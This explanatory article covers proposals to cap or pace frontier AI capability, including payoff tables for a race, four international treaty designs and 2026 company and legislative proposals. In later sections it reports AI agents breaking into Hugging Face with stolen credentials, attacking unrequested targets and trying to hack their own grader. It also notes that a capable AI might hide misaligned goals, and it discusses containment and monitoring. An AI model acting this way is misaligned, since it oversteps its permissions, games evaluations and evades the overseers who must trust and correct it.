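# Capping AI Capability to Avoid an Arms Race

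## What does it mean to cap AI capability, and how could that prevent a race?

A capability cap is an agreed or imposed limit on how capable AI systems may become, or on the inputs that make them capable. People propose caps for several reasons, including fear of accidents, misuse and systems that escape human control. Another reason is to prevent a race, in which a company or government builds a more powerful system that it believes may be dangerous because it expects a rival to build it first otherwise. Proponents argue that if all the competitors stop at the same level, none of them has to hurry. Caps face the same difficulties as arms control, since rivals have to accept the limit, keep to it, and be able to tell whether the others do.

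Most proposals concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. Several address future superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### How developers make a frontier model, and which inputs a limit could act on

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one in stages. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For text, the task is to predict the next piece. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of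 specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

Post-training then refines the base model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't want. In mathematics and programming, they can often check answers automatically, which makes the method easy to repeat many times. Developers can also improve answers to hard problems by using computation ("compute") at run time, when somebody uses the finished model. They let the model write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers.

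For about a decade, most gains in AI capability came from bigger training runs. Since the start of 2025, according to the same report, they have come increasingly from post-training and from compute used at run time. A cap on the size of pretraining runs would therefore miss a good part of recent progress.

A cap can limit capability itself, as measured by tests, or one of its inputs. Chips are the most tangible input. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on AI risk in a personal capacity, points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. Another input is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which depends on how many chips run for how long. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed tracking compute and energy use as a practical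 basis for international oversight. A cap could also limit spending, since building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Research effort is harder to limit. Better methods, usually called algorithmic progress, achieve the same capability with less compute, so capability keeps rising if only compute or spending is capped. Carlsmith says one reason a halt lasting decades would probably fail is that it is difficult to restrict such research verifiably. The newest candidate for a cap is the help AI gives to AI research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety work.

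Followers can gain capability more cheaply than leaders through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot directly advance the frontier. A cap on the leaders' models therefore slows followers too, though it also gives them time to catch up.

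### Cap, tiers, pacing, pause and ban

A fixed cap is a limit that no developer may exceed, such as a given test score or amount of training compute. Passing a safety test does not exempt a developer from the cap.

Capability tiers are defined bands of capability, each with its own permissions or safeguards. A developer may move up after showing that the safeguards for the next tier are in place. Carlsmith prefers tiers to a single long stop. If a single stop fails, the race resumes as before, whereas tiers apply restraint again at every new level and give developers a way to earn permission to continue.

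Pacing means slowing the rate of capability gains without fixing a permanent ceiling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, popularized the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In 2023, OpenAI floated a more literal version, an agreed limit on how much frontier capability may grow per year. By November 2026, Amodei had moved towards a tiered approach. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that he would rather block models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap compute.

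A pause stops work for a time. The best-known example is the open letter of March 2023, which asked for six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter drew over 30,000 signatures. A ban forbids a kind of system outright. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts their bill with Amodei's gentler proposal.

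Actual proposals mix these forms. The 2023 letter combined a pause with a threshold, since it exempted weaker systems. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which is a cap that the company expects to raise.

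Any of these measures can bind one company, one country's industry or a set of rival states, but they work better at some scales than others. One company can pause or slow down immediately, without anyone else's agreement. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to do this: "burning a lead", where a developer spends its head start on safety work, and "dropping out of the race", where it accepts falling behind. Freedom Bunker reported Amodei's estimate that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A fixed cap that one company imposes on itself therefore does little to stop the race, because competitors soon exceed it.

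Tiers and pacing suit a national industry, where a regulator can inspect companies and refuse permission. A fixed cap or a ban is meant to limit the AI that exists anywhere in the world, so it is much less useful if it applies in only one country. This distinction also clarifies some of the disagreement about pauses. Amodei objects that authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to a pause by America alone and asks Amodei whether a pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable.

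### The race as a table of payoffs

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing to superintelligence. Each values a world order it leads at 100 points, one its rival leads at 20, a shared one at 60, and a catastrophe in which humanity dies or loses control at 0. Each trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, so it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it builds superintelligence first and 30% if its rival does. If neither races, it puts the chance at 10%. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

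Racing alone gives an expected score of 0.8 × 100 = 80, and holding back while the rival races gives 0.7 × 20 = 14. If both hold back, each side's expected score is 0.9 × 60 = 54. If both race, it is the average of 80 and 14, which is 47. In each cell below, A's score comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 54, 54 | 14, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 14 | 47, 47 |

Both sides would rather both hold back (54) than both race (47). But A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 80 instead of 54 if B holds back and 47 instead of 14 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

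The result depends heavily on the assumed risks. Carlsmith uses higher ones: a 50% chance of extinction if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. On the same scale, joint restraint still scores 54, but racing alone falls to 50, joint racing to 29 and being left behind to 8. A now wants to hold back if B does, and to race only if B races. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, which has two stable outcomes instead of the prisoner's dilemma's one. That makes it more hopeful, but with these numbers A should still hold back only if it is more than 84% sure that B will.

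At the other extreme, a government may see no danger of catastrophe. Joint restraint and joint racing then both score 60, so it gains nothing from an agreement. Carlsmith also describes this case, in which a player who thinks the risk isn't real will rush whatever the others do, and would not want even a deal in which everyone slows down. The argument for a mutual cap therefore depends on what the players believe about the danger, as do the results of formal models of the race, such as the one by Roussel and colleagues.

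*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that anyone with a reason to race must also accept that they face a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state. If so, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. This shows how bad a loss of control would be, but not how likely it is, and the table depends on both. The paper partly addresses likelihood by arguing that only a very sudden leap in capability would give a decisive advantage, because rivals could match a gradual one, and that control should in theory be hardest during a sudden leap. A government confident in its own engineers could still reject the claim about control.

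### Companies racing and states racing

The table fits two different contests. One is between companies, which compete for customers, staff and investment. A company that falls behind loses revenue, but it usually survives and can catch up. A government also has authority over all the competitors and can impose one rule on them. Companies still face real pressure. OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards.

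States have no such authority over them, and they may believe that their independence is at stake. The race here is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rival less safe, the rival responds in kind, and both end up less secure, even if neither wanted to attack. AI makes this worse because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, nobody can count AI capability the way analysts count planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how far ahead the other is. Katzke and Futerman add that a government that thinks a rival's project would cancel its own nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project is finished.

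Observers disagree about how far such a race has already begun. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as very competent humans. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think the narrative of a race has taken hold in the United States, but that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke China into racing by trying to win.

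The rivalry between states also makes it harder to settle the rivalry between companies, which would otherwise be the easier of the two. Opponents of domestic limits argue that restraint at home gives China an advantage.

### Two ways a cap could help

In the trust dilemma, A races because B might, and A wants to avoid the score of 8 for being left behind. A cap that both sides can check raises A's confidence that B has stopped. Once that confidence passes 84%, stopping is in A's own interest, so no punishment is needed. A shared standard has the same effect among companies, because a cautious company no longer has to worry that it alone is falling behind.

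Reassurance does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because A gains 26 points by racing even when it is certain that B will hold back. A cap therefore has to change what rivals can gain by racing. Penalties worth more than 26 points would do this, and so would early discovery. If B notices the breach in time to start racing too, A ends up with 47 points instead of 80, so A does worse by cheating than by complying once the chance of this exceeds about 79%. Setting the cap well below the point at which a lead becomes decisive also helps, because a small overshoot then wins little and the other side has longer to respond.

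### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI now does much of the work of building AI, and the companies that build it have started asking for limits. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and it shortens the time available for agreeing on a limit. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. In November 2026 the company wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that this was "not a natural position for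 me" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The change is only partial, since OpenAI had already suggested a yearly speed limit in 2023, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The two governments that matter most did not welcome the September appeal. Trump said no to a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto Romero reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

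## What limits between states have been proposed, and at what level?

Researchers and campaigners, rather than governments, have written the most detailed plans for a limit between states. Four of these plans cover most of the range. Andrea Miotti proposed a cap on training compute in 2023. Anthony Aguirre proposed a much higher cap in 2025, and later that year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement with the same cap as Miotti's. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to stop at the level of the best human experts and go on to superintelligence later.

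### Miotti's global compute cap

Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, wrote *Taking control* (2023) for the governments about to meet at the UK's AI Safety Summit. Its central proposal was a worldwide ban on training any system with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which Miotti described as around the size of ChatGPT. Between a lower "danger threshold" and that limit, companies would have to show that a system was safe before they built it. Developers below the danger threshold, whom Miotti expected to be the vast majority, could carry on as before.

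Only one organisation, which Miotti called the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could cross the upper line. It would be a closed facility with an isolated network, where scientists from all the signatory countries would run the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). MAGIC would also enforce the cap and maintain a "kill switch", a set of procedures for halting training runs or withdrawing models in an emergency. Regulators would rehearse these procedures in drills. The cap would have no end date, but MAGIC's researchers and world leaders could go ahead with more powerful systems if they found compelling evidence that they could build them safely.

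A single laboratory would end the race between companies, because no company would be allowed to build the most capable AI. But states would have to trust whoever ran the laboratory, since it would hold the strongest AI. The later plans include no such laboratory. MIRI's researchers object that an international body knows no better than a company how to align superintelligence with what people want. The AI Futures Project considers any monopoly on advanced AI dangerous in itself.

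### Aguirre's high ceiling with tiers beneath it

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different scheme in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), mainly in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. He wants states to prohibit superintelligence and manage powerful general systems that fall short of it. A prohibition between rivals has to be as unambiguous as possible, so he bases it on compute, which inspectors can count.

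He proposes two caps. No more than 10^27 FLOP may go into any output of an AI system, and no system may run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. The speed limit covers compute used at run time, which a cap on training would miss. It is generous, roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Developers would have to report their compute once they reached 1% of either cap, at first in quarterly estimates and eventually with a cryptographic proof attached to each output.

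Below the caps, governments would license AI in tiers based on capability. In the lowest tier, a developer would only have to notify the regulator. In the highest, it would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development began. Aguirre expects such regulation to take years, so he would change liability law first. Companies that build a system combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence would be liable for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault, and in some cases their leaders could face criminal charges. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so its maker would face only the ordinary rules, as would the maker of a very capable general system that cannot act by itself.

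The caps would bind every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems, under an agreement that includes at least the United States and China. Aguirre thinks each of the two countries must first decide for itself that it does not want superintelligence, and that the treaty would then assure each that the other isn't building it. The caps are starting values, which governments could adjust. He expects the caps to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and methods improve. He leaves open whether people will one day choose to build a controllable form of AGI.

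States could still race up to Aguirre's ceiling, which is a thousand times higher than Miotti's, and the first to reach it might gain a great deal by exceeding it only slightly. At the levels where companies now compete, restraint would therefore depend on licences and liability, which each country would apply to its own industry. Aguirre concedes that the ceiling might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless it is quite low.

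### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete of the four designs, with a full treaty text and commentary on precedents. It comes from the technical governance team at MIRI, a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.

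Under the agreement, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would apply to new training, so people could keep using existing models.

A hardware rule supports these thresholds by barring anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore do modest training runs without supervision, but it could hardly reach the forbidden scale without an illegal cluster.

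Scher and colleagues set the upper limit at 10^24 FLOP, less than some existing models had already used in training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. They chose such a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and permanently losing control of one, which might happen if the limit is too high, would be far worse than missing out on some useful AI. They also considered algorithmic progress. By the time a treaty took effect, developers would probably get more out of 10^24 FLOP than they do today, potentially much more, so a limit that matched the best current models would soon permit better ones.

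The agreement also restricts research, to slow algorithmic progress. States would ban work that advances towards superintelligence, including some machine-learning research, and work that could undermine inspections. Interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers would help states check compliance. This looks like the weakest part of the design, because Carlsmith doubts that states can verifiably restrict such research.

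The United States and China form the core because a halt by one country, or by only these two, would not last. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore be the first members of an Executive Council and would bring in the rest of the world by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and by threatening sanctions. If necessary, they would disrupt a project that stayed outside the agreement. The council could add members and the parties could move the thresholds, but the team wants the council to have few enough governments to act quickly.

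The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist. They offer the full treaty as a goal and propose to reach it in stages, starting from current arrangements.

The November 2025 proposal was meant to stop AI development before AI could automate AI research. According to the proposal, the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had implemented it then. That automation is now well under way, so a treaty signed today would leave much stronger models in use than the proposal was designed for, and people could use those models to look for better AI methods. The treaty would therefore have to rely more heavily on restricting research than originally planned.

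### Plan A: stop at expert level, then continue

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a year-by-year scenario, not a treaty text. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what the group recommends, not what it forecasts. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

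Plan A's limit on AI capability changes over time. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, according to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models again under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Development stops in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI". *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, places this around the level of the greatest human geniuses. Such systems would also be cheaper and faster than people. Development resumes around 2040, once researchers are very confident that they can align something smarter. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a decade might not be enough. The plan allows the pause to continue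 indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved.

Alexander argues for stopping there rather than sooner because AI at this level could still be safe to use without being fully trustworthy. It would be similar enough to today's systems that today's alignment techniques might mostly work. If they didn't, guards and security measures could keep it inside its data centres, where AIs from rival companies and countries would watch everything it did. He does not think these measures would contain a superintelligence. In the meantime, the AIs would work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in ten years, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do so in a few.

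Plan A permits far more than the MIRI agreement. Most businesses and members of the public would keep using AI close to the frontier, and many could do so without records being kept. Companies would have to log its use in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics or the construction of robots and chips. AIs that do AI research would run only in special monitored data centres. Even with these limits, Plan A predicts that economic output will grow so fast that governments agree to hold it to one doubling a year, and that only 8% of Americans will have jobs by 2036–37. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the plan as far from anti-AI propaganda.

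Under the scheme, the United States and China would agree on which capabilities are too dangerous and which algorithms to allow. Each would then regulate its own companies, without a global regulator. Other countries with major AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain would join later. Alexander describes them as observers with little real voting power, who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

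Plan A takes the opposite approach to MIRI on research. It also limits how fast companies improve their algorithms, but makes almost everything they discover public at once. A company would then gain little by finding a dangerous new method, because its competitors would see it immediately, and outside experts could check the safety arguments. The drawback is that secret projects could read the research too. Plan A estimates very roughly that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them this way, compared with about 14% if governments confined the researchers to secure sites. It still favors openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects.

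The strangest element is "mutually assured compute destruction". Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the other's new capacity. Each might hold a remote kill switch for the other's data centres, or the data centres might be built in third countries, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack could happen without killing anyone or starting a war.

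Plan A deliberately creates a compute overhang, which is computing capacity that builds up under a limit and allows a sudden jump in AI capability when the limit ends. The post *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while software progress is on hold. If the agreed destruction failed, or only one side carried it out, the resulting race would be much faster than the one the plan prevented.

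Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. 80,000 Hours also reports that he now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so regulating American companies would slow both countries.

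### The four designs compared

| | Ceiling | Who is bound | What stays allowed | Who decides changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP of training | Everyone except MAGIC | Systems below the cap, with safety evidence in the regulated band | MAGIC and world leaders | Until MAGIC has strong evidence of safety |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second | All jurisdictions that host AI, with the US and China at the core | Licensed systems below the caps | Governments | No fixed end |
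| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP of training, plus limits on research | The US and China first, then all countries | Existing models, small training runs, and monitored runs from 10^22 FLOP | The US–China Executive Council | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |
| AI Futures Project | A rising limit on capability, with a stop at top-expert level | The US and China first, then other countries with major AI programmes or chip industries | Most uses of AI near the frontier, and monitored research | The US and China jointly | About ten years to superintelligence, or longer if alignment stays unsolved |

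### How close to danger should a ceiling be?

The main disagreement is between MIRI and the AI Futures Project. Both think superintelligence could kill everyone and want the United States and China to prevent a race to it. MIRI would cap AI capability far below the dangerous level because nobody knows where that level is. The AI Futures Project would allow capability much closer to it, because stronger AI could help solve the problem before the agreement collapses.

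Whether a low or a high ceiling is better depends on how likely the treaty is to collapse and how dangerous it is to develop expert-level AI. As a rough illustration, suppose that under a low ceiling, people would need 30 years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Under a high ceiling, they would spend 5 years developing expert-level AI, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and then need only 3 more years with its help. A plan succeeds if it avoids catastrophe and the research finishes before the treaty collapses. If the treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the low ceiling succeeds 21% of the time (0.95^30) and the high ceiling 53% (0.8 × 0.95^8). If the yearly chance is only 0.5%, the low ceiling does better, by 86% to 77%. The two do equally well when the collapse risk is about 1% a year, or about 3% if the chance of catastrophe is 50%.

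These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the ceiling. If treaties tend to break down within a decade or two, the case for using the time quickly is strong. Alexander takes this view and gives two further reasons for haste, which would apply even if a treaty held for 30 years. First, chips and methods will keep improving until a dangerous system no longer needs a large data centre. Second, he cites an estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which a hidden project might use to reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade.

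The calculation also assumes that AI at expert level would speed up safety research. If it didn't, the low ceiling would be better whatever the rate of collapse, because raising capability to that level would add risk and save no time. Kokotajlo gives a reason to doubt the assumption when he explains why alignment is hard. A capable AI with the wrong goals might notice this and hide it until it no longer had to. Under Plan A, researchers would rely on such systems for the work meant to tell honest AI from dishonest AI. They would start with containment and mutual monitoring, and trust the AIs with more only as the evidence improved. That is sensible, but it requires regulators to judge correctly and repeatedly how much capability the safeguards can handle, whereas under MIRI's plan they would mostly have to enforce a single numerical limit.

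States can also correct a low ceiling more easily than a high one, by raising it when they know more, though they lose some time. Aguirre, whose own caps are much higher than MIRI's, warns that once a system is built, there is enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. A government that discovers it has gone too far may not be able to go back. But a ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP requires states to give up more from the first day, which makes them less likely to sign and perhaps more likely to leave. The AI Futures Project's case depends on a margin of safety at expert level that nobody has yet measured, though it does not require states to see clearly where the danger begins.

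## What limits have companies and lawmakers proposed within one country?

Limits within one country don't need a treaty. In the United States, several of the limits proposed in 2026 came from the companies they would restrain. Anthropic has the longest history with the idea and has published the most detailed company plan.

### How Anthropic stopped staying behind

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in its early years it had a reputation for not pushing the frontier with its releases. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a commercial rush. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. People disagree about how much it had promised. Some thought it had promised never to release a model better than its rivals' best, but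 its public statements committed it only to being careful. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competitors on most common benchmarks.

Amodei now defends being in the lead. In his second essay on pacing, he describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that safer practices are possible and the others copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race on safety, and that it could set a good example from second place.

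Anthropic still holds some models back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Amodei said that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Withholding a release keeps a model from customers, but the company can still use it internally to help build the next one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. It estimated that on well-specified tasks the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

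### The employees' letter and the September essay

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing dangerous AI work, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar admissions from Anthropic, Meta and Google over the following two months.

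A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI development. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking for the ability to slow development, not for a slowdown yet.

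Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But OpenAI's official response was that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

In September Amodei argued that the time had come. He cited the faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thought an extra year or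 two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access close to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so. The second step would do most to slow the race between companies, but Amodei warned that some forms of it are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle because it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Alberto Romero reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that Altman promised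 to let evaluators into OpenAI too.

### The White House Accord

Donald Trump refused a slowdown, but on September 29 he signed a joint commitment with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitment as voluntary, and the signatories called it "morally binding".

Under this White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company promises four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out in detail:

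- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives everybody's reports and oversees the repairs.

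The accord doesn't limit capability or the pace of development, so a company could satisfy all four layers with a model of any capability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also leaves each company to find its own auditor and test method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord might slightly reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint, since a careful company would know that its competitors were also paying for audits, but it does not stop any of them from racing. The signatories said it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

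### Two proposals on November 30

Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published new proposals within hours of each other. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on superintelligence that would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it was too far beyond their understanding. NDTV Profit reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The requirements for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

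Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. They also gave governments no specific role. The limits would depend on agreement between companies, so a company that expected to win the race would have little reason to accept them.

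The Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) summarises the five principles of the law Amodei wanted. Companies would assess the risks of models they train and use internally, as well as those they sell, and would publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. After training a powerful new model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable, with narrow exceptions for safety work. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

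The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI-driven AI research from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model first. The power to block models resembles the capability tiers described earlier, though Amodei's outline does not set the thresholds. He wants these measures in law because one careless company can endanger the public even if the others behave well, and he cites the regulation of aviation and medicines as precedents.

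This went further than a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. The draft was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. It would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argued that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company was still working out whether its newest ideas on pacing could become legislation, and that it would revise the passage on state law. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from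 lawsuits.

### What the companies have stopped doing

OpenAI used its September pause in training and evaluation to work on safety and security. On September 28, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns.

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. It will extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by then. The company is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety, alignment and oversight, and plans to move more than 100 others.

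A six-week delay is a sacrifice because the leading American companies are so close together. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up about half of it. But six weeks is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for safety research, and competitors that don't pause will keep advancing AI capability. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

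Anthropic's voluntary rule is an even smaller restraint. It requires the company to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. If a company finished a new frontier model every 13 weeks, a two-week wait would still let its researchers use the newest model for this work for 11 weeks. With a 90-day wait, the upper figure Amodei proposes for a law, they would nearly always be working with the previous model. The voluntary rule is therefore mostly a trial of the procedure, and Amodei himself calls it an experiment.

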